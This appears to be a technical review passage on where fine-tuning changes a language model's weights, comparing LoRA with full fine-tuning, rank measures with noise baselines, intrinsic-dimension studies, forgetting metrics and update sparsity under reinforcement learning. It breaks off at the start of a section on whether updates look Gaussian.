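# Where fine-tuning changes a language model's weights, and how many directions the change uses

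## Weight updates and the ways to measure their rank

Fine-tuning trains a pretrained language model further on a smaller, more specific body of data, so that the model follows instructions, writes better code or handles a specialist field. Pretraining sets the model's weights by training it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large amount of text. The weights are millions or billions of numbers, most of them arranged in a few hundred matrices. Fine-tuning changes these numbers, usually by a little. The weight update is the new value of each weight minus the old one, and it has one matrix of changes for every matrix in the model.

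The structure of the update matters for two reasons. If it is simple, a training method that uses few resources can produce it, and a small file can store it. The update is also the whole difference between the two models, so it includes the changes that caused any loss of ability during fine-tuning.

### The matrices inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers built to the same design. An embedding matrix supplies one vector for each token of the input. Each layer takes in the list of token vectors and returns a list of the same shape (Jokar, *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, 2026). A layer does this in two steps, attention and a small feed-forward network called the MLP, and adds each step's output to that step's input. The running total is called the residual stream.

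Attention moves information between positions in the text. The query, key and value projections are three matrices that turn each token vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key determines how much of the other position's value goes into the result at the first. Several attention heads do this in parallel. In GPT-3, the example used in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), token vectors have 12,288 entries. Each layer has 96 heads, and each head's queries, keys and values have 128 entries. A fourth matrix, the output projection, maps the joined results of the heads back into the residual stream.

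The MLP works on each position separately. In the gated form that most open models now use, it has three matrices. The gate projection and the up projection both map the token vector to a longer one; a nonlinear function f acts on the gate's result; the model multiplies the two long vectors entry by entry (⊗), and the down projection brings the product back to the original length:

MLP(x) = W_down ( f(W_gate x) ⊗ W_up x )

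*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use the SwiGLU version of this block.

Each layer has seven weight matrices: query, key, value, output, gate, up and down. Each kind is called a module. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with 24 layers and therefore 168 such matrices. Its query and output projections are 896 by 896, while its key and value projections are only 128 by 896 because groups of query heads share their keys and values. The gate and up matrices are 4,864 by 896, and the down matrix is 896 by 4,864. Together, these three MLP matrices hold almost 88 percent of the weights in a layer.

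The output head, or unembedding, comes after the last layer and is a matrix that turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Some models reuse the embedding matrix as the output head, which is called weight tying. *Emergence of the transformer architecture as the score of entropic laws* (2026) notes that the original transformer did this. Altaf measures only the seven projections, not the embeddings or the output head.

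### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Let W be one pretrained weight matrix with m rows and n columns, so that it takes in a vector of n numbers and puts out a vector of m numbers. Fine-tuning turns it into W_tuned, and the weight update is

ΔW = W_tuned − W

Full fine-tuning trains every weight in the model. It starts from the pretrained values and takes many small steps, each in the direction that makes the training text more probable. The resulting change ΔW to an m × n weight matrix can take any form, so it has mn free numbers.

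Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does restrict it. As Hu, Shen and colleagues set out in *LoRA* (2021), the method freezes W and places two thin matrices beside it: A, with r rows and n columns, and B, with m rows and r columns. The rank r is a number that the user picks, usually far smaller than m or n. For an input x the layer now computes

W x + (α/r) B A x

where α is a constant that the user also sets. A starts out random and B starts at zero, so that BA is zero too and training begins exactly at the pretrained model. The optimiser then changes only A and B. At the end the user can add (α/r)BA into W once and for all, and the tuned model runs as fast as the original.

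LoRA trains r(m + n) numbers per matrix, where full fine-tuning trains mn. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, the example that Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) use in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8 percent as many. But every column of BA is a mixture of the r columns of B, so the update cannot use more than r independent directions. Hu and colleagues accepted this limit because they hypothesized that the updates a model needs have a low "intrinsic rank".

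The factor α/r affects every comparison between ranks, because an experiment that varies r and leaves α fixed also varies the strength of the update. If α stays at 16 while r rises from 16 to 256, the factor falls from 1 to 1/16, and the larger adapter learns more slowly because of the scaling, not its rank. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) therefore divides by the square root of r instead. Biderman and colleagues set α = 2r, which fixes the factor at 2. At rank 256, they found that α = 512 did much better than 256 or 32 at every learning rate they tried.

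The user also chooses which modules receive adapters. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices and froze the MLP. Biderman and colleagues follow the later practice of adapting all seven attention and MLP matrices in each layer.

LoRA and full fine-tuning can both be used for different kinds of training. The two main kinds after pretraining are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. In RL, the model writes its own answers, a checker or a second model gives each one a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Studies of weight updates also often cover two related methods. Continued pretraining is ordinary next-token training on text from one field, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

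### Read directions, write directions and strengths

The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of very simple ones. For an update it gives

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_N u_N v_Nᵀ

with N equal to the smaller of m and n. Each term works in the same way. The vector vᵢ is a read direction: its dot product with the input x is the amount of that direction present in x. The number σᵢ, a singular value, is a strength that multiplies this amount. The vector uᵢ is a write direction, along which the result goes into the output. All read directions are at right angles to one another, and so are all write directions, so no term repeats the work of another. By convention the strongest term comes first, and the list of singular values in that order is the spectrum of the matrix.

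The energy of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values, which equals the sum of its squared entries (the squared Frobenius norm). Each singular value σᵢ corresponds to one direction, and that direction's share of the energy is pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ². A direction whose singular value is ten times as large as another's therefore has a hundred times the energy.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. For a LoRA update, the rank is at most r. For a full fine-tuning update, this measure is of little use, because thousands of small training steps leave almost no singular values at exactly zero. Altaf notes that real updates are full rank in this strict sense. Studies therefore use less strict counts, any of which may be called "effective rank".

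### Five soft counts of directions

Five measures recur, and Altaf defines them side by side:

- Threshold count: the number of singular values that are at least some fraction of the largest, here σᵢ ≥ 0.01 σ₁.
- 90% energy rank: the smallest k for which p₁ + … + p_k ≥ 0.9. Biderman and colleagues use this one.
- Entropy effective rank: exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ. The shares q come from the singular values themselves, without squaring.
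- Participation ratio: 1/Σpᵢ².
- Stable rank: Σσᵢ²/σ₁², the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, which is the same as 1/p₁.

If k directions were equally strong and the rest zero, each measure would equal k, except the 90% energy rank, which would be nine tenths of k, rounded up. The measures give different values when the spectrum is uneven. Suppose an update has 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and the other 99 equal to 1. Its energy is 10² + 99 × 1² = 199. The strongest direction holds 100/199 of that energy, or about half, and each of the others holds about 0.5%.

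The threshold count uses a cutoff of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. All 100 values exceed it, so the count is 100. Every direction above the cutoff counts equally, however weak it is, so the result depends on the weak tail and on the choice of cutoff. Any cutoff above a tenth of σ₁ would reduce the count to 1.

The 90% energy rank is 81. The target is 0.9 × 199 = 179.1. The strongest direction supplies 100, and the remaining 79.1 takes 80 of the weak directions. The weak directions again determine the rank, because together they hold about half the energy and each holds only a little.

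The entropy effective rank uses the singular values without squaring them. They sum to 10 + 99 = 109, so the strongest direction has q = 10/109 ≈ 0.0917 and each weak one has q = 1/109 ≈ 0.00917. The entropy is 0.0917 × 2.389 + 99 × 0.00917 × 4.691 ≈ 4.48, and exp(4.48) ≈ 88. The strongest direction has half the energy but only 9 percent of the unsquared sum, so it lowers the effective rank only slightly.

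The participation ratio gives the opposite result. The sum of squared shares is (100² + 99 × 1²)/199² = 10,099/39,601 ≈ 0.255, and the participation ratio is its inverse, about 3.9. The strongest direction contributes 99 percent of the sum.

The stable rank is 199/100, or 1.99. It depends only on the total energy and the strength of the top direction. If a single direction of strength √99 replaced the 99 weak ones, the stable rank would still be 1.99, even though the matrix would have only two directions.

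So one and the same matrix has "about 100 directions" or "about 2", and neither number contains a mistake. Altaf points out that three of the measures belong to a single family, the exponentials of the Rényi entropies,

R_a = (Σ pᵢᵃ)^(1/(1−a))

in which a higher order a gives the strong directions more influence. Order 0 counts the nonzero directions, and the threshold count is a version of it with a cutoff. Order 2 is the participation ratio, and in the limit of infinite order the formula becomes the stable rank. For every matrix R_a can only stay level or fall as the order rises. It follows that a stable rank below the participation ratio of the same update is no discovery about fine-tuning; it could not have come out otherwise.

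### Why a raw value needs a noise baseline

An 896 by 896 matrix filled with random numbers has a stable rank of about 224. If the update to a query projection of that size had a stable rank of 200, it would be barely distinguishable from noise by its stable rank, even though 200 is far below the maximum of 896.

The value for noise comes from a short calculation. Fill an m by n matrix with independent random entries of mean 0 and variance 1. Its energy is the sum of mn squared entries and so close to mn. Random-matrix theory puts its largest singular value close to √m + √n when the matrix is large. The stable rank is then about

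mn / (√m + √n)²

For a square random matrix, the formula gives a stable rank of n²/(4n) = n/4, a quarter of full rank. It gives 0.527 of full rank for the 128 by 896 key and value projections of Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.490 for its MLP matrices. Altaf's random matrices matched the prediction to within 0.01 for every shape. A key projection and a query projection with the same stable rank, as a fraction of the maximum, are therefore not equally concentrated, and differences in raw values between modules partly reflect their shapes.

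Altaf obtains the noise baseline in two ways. For models he trained himself he subtracts two independent random initialisations of the same network; for released models he draws one matrix of Gaussian random numbers for each weight matrix. On Qwen2.5-0.5B the two agree closely, with average stable ranks of 0.436 and 0.434 of the maximum. The baseline differs far more between measures than between these two methods:

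| Measure | Invented spectrum, % of 100 directions | Random matrices in the shapes of Qwen2.5-0.5B, % of full rank |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count (0.01 σ₁) | 100 | 99.6 |
| Entropy effective rank | 88 | 92.8 |
| 90% energy rank | 81 | 71.6 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 75.4 |
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 43.6 |

Pure noise produces a threshold count in the high nineties, so such a count alone gives almost no information. The invented spectrum even has a higher 90% energy rank than the random matrices, because its 99 weak directions all have the same singular value. The singular values of a random matrix taper off, and the weakest hold so little energy that the others reach 90% without them.

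A value below the baseline shows only that the update has some structure. Gaussian noise is the least structured reference possible, and Altaf found that even the difference between two unrelated trained models has a value well below that baseline. Showing that a particular kind of training has a particular effect on the update also requires a comparison with other training runs.

### How studies measure forgetting

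Forgetting here means that the model gets worse on text like its pretraining data, or on tasks outside the fine-tuning data. Researchers usually measure it in one of two ways.

One measure of forgetting is the loss on general text, which is the average, over all tokens, of −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) defines forgetting as the rise in this loss on the original corpus between the start and end of fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) uses the pretraining loss after fine-tuning. Some studies instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

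Text loss is sensitive, but it also rises when a model has only changed its writing style. Altaf reports a perplexity on Wikipedia text of 18.1 for the base version of Qwen3-0.6B and 50.1 for the instruction-tuned version. The tuned version still scored higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with 64.5 percent against 59.5 when each version was given the prompt format that suits it.

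The other way is to score the model on benchmarks unrelated to the fine-tuning task. Biderman and colleagues average the scores from three multiple-choice tests: HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene), WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Challenge (school science). Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, use the same average for their larger model and a form of text loss for their smaller one. Another common choice is MMLU, which has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) runs it before and after fine-tuning on industrial documents.

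A model's average score can stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 6,400 instruction examples and tested it on the hard ARC questions. Accuracy fell only from 54.1 to 52.0 percent, but the tuned model gave a different answer from the original on 32.8 percent of the questions. He therefore measures forgetting as the cross-entropy of the tuned model against the original model's predictions, ignoring the correct answers. This measure detects changes that cancel out in an average, although it also counts a corrected mistake as forgetting.

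Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, avoid that by going question by question and counting only those that the model answered correctly before training and wrongly after. They then subtract what guessing would produce. The correction is needed because two models that guess at random on a two-choice test would show 25 percent forgetting with no knowledge to forget: half of the first model's answers are right by luck, and the second gets half of those wrong. With k choices and accuracies a_before and a_after, the expected share of such flips is

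(1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

Even the corrected figure may reflect knowledge that the model still holds but no longer produces when asked, as Harmon and colleagues acknowledge.

Researchers ask three main questions about weight updates. The first is which layers and which of the seven modules take most of the update. The second is how many directions the update uses, and published answers range from a handful to nearly all of them. The third is how the shape of an update relates to forgetting. In particular, Shuttleworth and colleagues found new dominant directions in LoRA-tuned matrices, which they named intruder dimensions, and the question is whether these cause the loss of earlier abilities or only accompany it.

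## The view that fine-tuning needs only a few directions

The oldest view is that fine-tuning needs only a few directions in each weight matrix, because a pretrained model already has almost everything a new task requires. The studies that established this view, published from 2018 to 2023, are now out of date because, apart from GPT-3, they mostly used small models and short classification tasks. Since 2025, support has come mainly from reinforcement learning, where adapters with a dozen trainable numbers have raised mathematics scores.

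### Intrinsic dimension

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how many numbers training has to adjust before a network can solve a task. Their toy example is a list of 1,000 numbers that must meet ten conditions. The first hundred must sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on. Within each group, 99 of the numbers can take any value as long as the last one corrects the sum. The solutions therefore form a flat set of 990 dimensions, and the intrinsic dimension of the problem is 1,000 − 990 = 10. In general, it is D − s, where D is the number of weights and s is the dimension of the set of solutions. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) generalises this definition to other learning problems.

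Nobody can calculate s for a real network. Li and colleagues estimate the intrinsic dimension by training inside a random slice of the weight space:

1. Take the starting weights θ₀, a list of D numbers, and keep them fixed.
2. Draw a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and keep it fixed as well.
3. Train only a list z of d numbers, which starts at zero, and set the weights to θ = θ₀ + Pz.
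4. Repeat with larger d until the network reaches 90 percent of the score that it gets when all D weights are free. The smallest d that does so is called d₉₀.

A random slice of dimension d will almost surely meet a flat set of solutions of dimension s if d + s is at least D, and almost surely miss it otherwise. In the toy problem, solutions appear at d = 10, as expected. For a network with 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits, Li and colleagues measured a d₉₀ of about 750, or 0.4 percent of the number of weights. This result depends heavily on the 90 percent threshold. When they required a solution in the slice to perform as well as the fully trained network, the necessary dimension varied widely and sometimes came close to D.

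Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models, with the pretrained weights as θ₀. For RoBERTa-Large, a text classification model with 355 million weights, an ordinary matrix P with d = 1,000 would take up 1.42 terabytes, so they used a chain of structured random matrices that gives a similar projection without storing P. Their better variant also trains one scale factor per layer, which counts towards d. They tested it on two paraphrase tasks, MRPC (about 3,700 training pairs of sentences) and QQP (about 363,000 pairs of questions).

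| Model | d₉₀ on MRPC | d₉₀ on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

On MRPC, RoBERTa-Large needs one trained number for every 1.7 million weights. Across a larger collection of models, including BART, T5 and XLM-R, Aghajanyan and colleagues found that d₉₀ on MRPC fell as the number of weights rose. These models differ in pretraining as well as size, because training a matched series from scratch would have required too much compute. To isolate the effect of pretraining better, they retrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured d₉₀ on six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell throughout, and was lower for easy tasks than for hard ones at every stage. Li and colleagues had found that size alone had very little effect on d₉₀ for digit classifiers trained from random weights. Their largest network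 had 24 times as many weights as their smallest, but d₉₀ differed by a factor of only 1.33. The low values for language models therefore seem likely to come largely from pretraining.

The 90 percent threshold is again low. Full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Large scores 90.9 percent on MRPC, so a model that scores 81.8 percent would count as a solution.

### From few numbers to few directions

Hu and colleagues drew their low-rank hypothesis from these results by analogy, but the results do not imply it. In the random-slice method, each trained number multiplies a random pattern that covers the whole model. The update to any one weight matrix is therefore a weighted sum of random matrices, which generally has full rank even with 207 trained numbers, or only one. Conversely, a rank-1 adapter on a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix of GPT-3 uses a single direction but trains 24,576 numbers. The low-rank hypothesis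 needed separate evidence because how many numbers are trained does not determine how many directions the update uses.

Hu and colleagues trained GPT-3 with adapters of rank 1, 2, 4, 8 and 64. They tested it on WikiSQL, where the model writes a database query to answer a question, and MultiNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another. With adapters on all four attention matrices, accuracy at ranks 1 and 64 was 74.1 and 73.9 percent on WikiSQL, and 91.2 and 91.4 percent on MultiNLI. WikiSQL scores vary by about half a point between random seeds, so rank made no visible difference there. Rank mattered somewhat when only the query matrix had an adapter, with WikiSQL accuracy rising from 68.8 percent at rank 1 to 70.5 percent at rank 4. Spreading a fixed number of adapter weights over more matrices worked better than using a higher rank in one matrix.

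They then asked whether the larger adapters had learned anything that the small ones had missed. They took the leading i read directions of the rank-8 adapter and the leading j of the rank-64 adapter, as the columns of two matrices U and U′, and measured the overlap

φ = ‖UᵀU′‖² / min(i, j)

where the bars denote the Frobenius norm. The value is 1 if the smaller set of directions lies entirely inside the span of the larger and 0 if the two are at right angles. In the middle layer of GPT-3, the adapters shared one direction with an overlap above 0.5 and little beyond it. For two random directions in a space of 12,288 dimensions the expected value is below 0.0001, so the agreement on that one direction is no accident. Two rank-64 runs with different seeds also shared their leading directions, more of them in the query matrix than in the value matrix. Hu and colleagues concluded that the leading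 directions are the useful ones and that the rest may be mostly noise. Part of that noise could come from the method itself, since A starts out random, and any read direction that training barely moved would differ between two runs.

The useful directions were also much weaker in the pretrained matrix than its strongest ones. Hu and colleagues projected a query matrix onto the four read and four write directions of its rank-4 update and found a norm of 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for the matrix's own four strongest. The update had a norm of 6.91, about 21 times the pretrained matrix's norm in the same directions. The researchers suggest that LoRA amplifies features the model learned in pretraining but used only weakly.

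These tests cover two tasks, with the MLP matrices frozen, and every update came from LoRA. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to work for every task. They thought retraining the whole model could certainly do better on a task in a language absent from pretraining.

### Storing full updates at low rank

Ryu, Seo and Yoo (2023) tested this view on full fine-tuning in *Efficient Storage of Fine-Tuned Models via Low-Rank Approximation of Weight Residuals*. They trained every weight of RoBERTa-Large on the eight tasks of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and tracked the spectrum (the singular values) of the updates ΔW during training. They compared it with the spectrum of the pretrained weights and with the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, a noise baseline that describes the spectrum of a large random matrix. Early in training, the singular values of the updates began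 to fall off much faster than those of the pretrained weights. The number of directions varied unpredictably between tasks and between matrices of the same layer.

After training, they kept only the k terms with the largest singular values in the singular value decomposition of each update ΔW. They then added these truncated updates back to the pretrained weights and tested the model again.

| Directions kept per matrix | MNLI | QQP | MRPC | Average of eight tasks |
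|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 83.7 | 86.0 | 90.4 | 86.2 |
| 32 | 88.6 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 88.2 |
| 128 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 89.0 |
| 256 | 90.1 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 89.1 |
| All | 90.1 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 89.4 |

The result supports the view, but how strongly depends on the criterion. Eight of roughly 1,024 directions are enough on all eight tasks under the 90 percent rule used in the intrinsic-dimension studies. Recovering the original score takes about 128 directions on MNLI (MultiNLI) and more on QQP. These two tasks were also trained about 37 times as long as the others, and Ryu and colleagues suspect that this made their updates larger. So even among small classification tasks, the number of directions that matter appears to grow with the amount of training.

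### Rank 1 and below in reinforcement learning

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, combine the two economies. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the r strongest directions of each pretrained matrix W, with write directions U, strengths Σ and read directions V, and sets

ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_u P_u)Vᵀ

Each Pᵢ is a fixed random r × r matrix, and only the numbers v₁ to v_u are trained. All matrices in the model can share these numbers, so one short list can control every ΔW. Morris and colleagues use r = 2 because larger values gave worse results in their trials. Every ΔW therefore has a rank of at most two.

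They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K with GRPO, a form of RL that samples several answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. With 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, the model reached 91 percent accuracy. SFT reached 83 percent with the same 13 numbers and only 84 percent with 120. They estimate that SFT needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

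Morris and colleagues explain the gap by the amount of information in the training signal. A reward of right or wrong carries at most one bit, so k sampled answers to a problem supply at most k bits. SFT trains the model to reproduce every token of an example solution, including wording that has no bearing on the answer. They also suggest that the model already has the knowledge needed for GSM8K and that training mainly changes the style of its answers, for instance by making the working longer. If so, the result is good evidence that a small change can bring out an existing ability, but weak evidence about learning something new.

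The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain because Morris and colleagues report the untrained model's score as 76 percent in their text but 88.2 percent in a results table, whose baselines come from earlier work. Training the 13 numbers therefore added either 15 points or about 3. The gain is clearer in the average over six mathematics benchmarks, which rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 trained numbers and to 53.2 with 196. Full fine-tuning reached 55.2. In these experiments, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come within 5 percent of full fine-tuning. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models.

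*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group, reports the same dependence on the model family, but stronger. The group ran TinyLoRA on ten models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. On Qwen2.5-7B, training four numbers with GRPO raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, by 6.9 points. Training 256 numbers raised it by 16.9 points, and ordinary LoRA, with 81 million, raised it by 28.5. On Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, training four numbers or fewer raised accuracy by at most 1.9 points. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have contained similar problems, which could explain the difference. A dozen numbers are enough for some models on some mathematics tests, but there is no good reason yet to assume the same for other models or subjects.

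The claim for rank 1 has broader support than the claim for 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues cite a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab in which LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1, with at least 3 million trained numbers. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes similar results in RL at minimal ranks. The number of directions LoRA uses also changes differently in RL and SFT. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the effective rank of the update fell during RL at every learning rate in the study but grew during SFT at intermediate learning rates. In the models that benefited from SFT, this growth accompanied better results.

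Extra rank can even harm training. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that training collapsed at high LoRA ranks in one GRPO set-up. Training did not collapse in Schulman's experiments, and *Structure Over Scale* attributes the difference to the combination of batch size, learning-rate schedule and training length rather than to a universal limit on rank.

### Whether full fine-tuning finds the small solution

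In nearly all of these studies, researchers restrict training to a few numbers or directions and find that the model still learns the task. This shows that a good solution exists within the restriction, but not that full fine-tuning, which has no such restriction, arrives at a low-rank solution. In the toy problem of Li and colleagues, movement along the 990 free dimensions doesn't change the loss, so an update can include any amount of it and still solve the problem perfectly. Of these studies, only the one by Ryu and colleagues examined full updates directly, and Biderman and colleagues found that full updates on more complex tasks are not low-rank.

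Training may not find a solution even when a small subspace contains one. Kulkarni and colleagues compared GRPO with a gradient-free search method, which proposes values for the few trained numbers, counts how many problems the model then solves, and uses the counts to choose the next values. With two trained numbers in Qwen2.5-7B and the same random subspaces for both methods, the search raised the MATH-500 score by 7.1 points, compared with 2.2 for GRPO.

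In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) examined the inference with data they fully controlled. They trained a small transformer, with 31 million weights, six layers and vectors of 256 entries, on invented facts about 120,000 subjects. Each subject had six attributes, each with one of 400 values. They then used full fine-tuning to change some of the facts and counted how many singular directions captured 95 percent of each ΔW.

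The count was under 40 of 256 for a change to a single fact, as the few-directions view would predict. It was much higher for changing ten facts or overwriting one attribute in all subjects, especially in the MLP matrices. When Iofinova and Alistarh trained only some of the layers, the count for these larger changes fell in every case, sometimes by a factor of ten, and edits of ten facts still succeeded. The count for the single fact rose by up to 27 percent. The same edit can thus produce a high-rank or a low-rank update, and the rank measured after full fine-tuning is partly a result of letting every layer change.

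The measured rank did not predict the necessary LoRA rank either. Iofinova and Alistarh found that adapters of rank 32 generally had to cover several layers to complete an edit, although full fine-tuning had produced lower-rank updates when it changed only a few layers. Adapters of rank 64 or more did not need to cover several layers. They conclude that the rank of a full update is not a helpful guide to choosing an adapter's rank. They tried no adapter below rank 32, so their experiments don't show how small an adapter could have made the single edit.

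The most telling case is overwriting an attribute, where full fine-tuning made a high-rank change and the edited models' accuracy on the remaining facts dropped to between 70 and 80 percent. The model could instead have kept all its stored facts and learned to give one fixed answer whenever a prompt asked for that attribute, which Iofinova and Alistarh describe as potentially a very lightweight change.

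## The view that full fine-tuning changes many directions

The opposing view is that full fine-tuning on a demanding task changes hundreds or thousands of directions in each matrix, even when a smaller update would have worked. Most of the evidence comes from measuring these updates directly in models with at least 7 billion weights, trained on programming, mathematics or instructions.

### Rank during continued pretraining

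Biderman and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had found low ranks because they used tasks that are easy for modern models. So they chose a case in which full fine-tuning had clearly learned more than LoRA. They trained Llama-2-7B on Python files from StarCoder, a collection of public source code, and decomposed the weight updates at eight points in training between 0.25 and 20 billion tokens.

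In one of the matrices, the 4,096 by 4,096 query projection in layer 26, the pretrained and tuned versions had nearly the same spectrum, and each took about 2,000 directions to reach 90 percent of its energy. The update's spectrum looked similar apart from its scale, and it took more than 1,500 directions to reach the same percentage.

They then calculated the 90% energy rank across layers and modules. After only 0.25 billion tokens, the updates already needed 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA adapter has, which is 160 to 1,600 directions for an adapter of rank 16. The rank rose as training continued. It was higher in the MLP than in attention, and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle. Matrix shapes may explain part of the difference between modules, as they do for random matrices.

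Biderman and colleagues also argue that the tuned spectra are unremarkable, because adding weak Gaussian noise to a weight matrix gives a similar result. However, they demonstrate this with random matrices rather than pretrained weights. They scale a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of Gaussian random numbers down to a tenth, add it to another Gaussian matrix of the same size, and find that both matrices and their sum have high rank. This shows that weak noise barely changes the spectrum of a random matrix, but not that real updates are like noise.

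Fine-tuning updates and random noise are hard to tell apart by their 90% energy rank alone. In a large square random matrix, about 51% of the directions, or roughly 2,090 of 4,096, hold 90% of the energy. Altaf found that other measures separate updates from noise much more clearly.

The analysis covers only continued pretraining, and Biderman and colleagues accept that instruction tuning may produce lower ranks. Even the earliest checkpoint had been trained on more than three times as many tokens as the 73 million in Magicoder, the programming instruction dataset they used elsewhere. They also point out that reconstructing an update may take more directions than performing the task does.

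### Sparse updates with full rank

Reinforcement learning leaves most of the stored weights unchanged, so it might seem to be an exception. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after RL, counting DPO and similar preference methods as RL. RL left between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of the weights unchanged, which they summarise as a change to 5–30 percent of the model. SFT left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged.

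The changes were not confined to a few layers. Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, and for four models the average rank of the updates was close to the maximum:

| Model and training method | Weights unchanged, % | Rank of updates, % of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B, DPO | 81.4 | 99.8 |
| Eurus 7B, PRIME (RL with rewards for single steps) | 77.0 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3 8B, KTO (a preference method) | 81.2 | 99.2 |
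| DeepSeek Math 7B, GRPO | 68.5 | 99.4 |

An update can be sparse and still have full rank. For example, a 4 by 4 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has only a quarter of its entries nonzero, but no row is a mixture of the others, so its rank is 4. A 4 by 4 matrix filled with ones has no zeros, but its rows are identical, so its rank is 1. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, adding 1 to each diagonal entry changes 0.024 percent of the entries and uses all 4,096 directions equally.

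A sparse matrix has low rank if its nonzero entries all lie in a few rows or columns. If only 40 rows change, for instance, the rank of the change can't exceed 40. The high ranks therefore show that RL spreads its changes across the rows and columns of each matrix. They don't show how strong the resulting directions are. Setting 5 percent of a large matrix's entries to random values, and the rest to zero, would almost certainly give full rank too.

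Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs from the same starting point, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. With PRIME, the restricted model solved 72.2 percent of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 69.8 percent for the unrestricted one. With DPO, the restricted model's average score on five tests was also slightly higher. In both cases, training a minority of the weights was enough to learn the task, although the original updates to those weights used nearly every direction.

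The sparsity seems to depend more on how familiar the training text is to the model than on RL itself. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on correct answers the model had written itself left 91.2 percent of the weights unchanged. DPO on unfamiliar text left only 7.7 percent unchanged in the Zephyr model.

Storage precision also affects these figures. Most released models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that rounding in this format erases changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracked 32-bit and bfloat16 copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model during RL. Between consecutive synchronisations, more than 99 percent of the weights changed in the 32-bit copy, but only about 0.6 percent in the bfloat16 copy. Rounding can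 also add weak directions to an update, because its errors are scattered across the matrix.

The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance for calling two weights equal. Mukherjee and colleagues ignore differences of up to 0.00001. For one Mistral model trained with PPO, another RL method, 81 percent of the weights are unchanged under this rule, but only 52 percent are under a tolerance a thousand times smaller. RL still leaves more weights unchanged than SFT under a stricter count. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which uses a test designed for bfloat16, reports that RL left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 percent.

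### Testing whether an update looks Gaussian

Du, Min and colleagues (2025) go further in *Location-Aware Cosine Adaptation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* and argue that a full update behaves like a matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers. They base their case for LoCA, their alternative to LoRA, on this claim. Their evidence comes from LLaMA-7B after full fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instruction examples.

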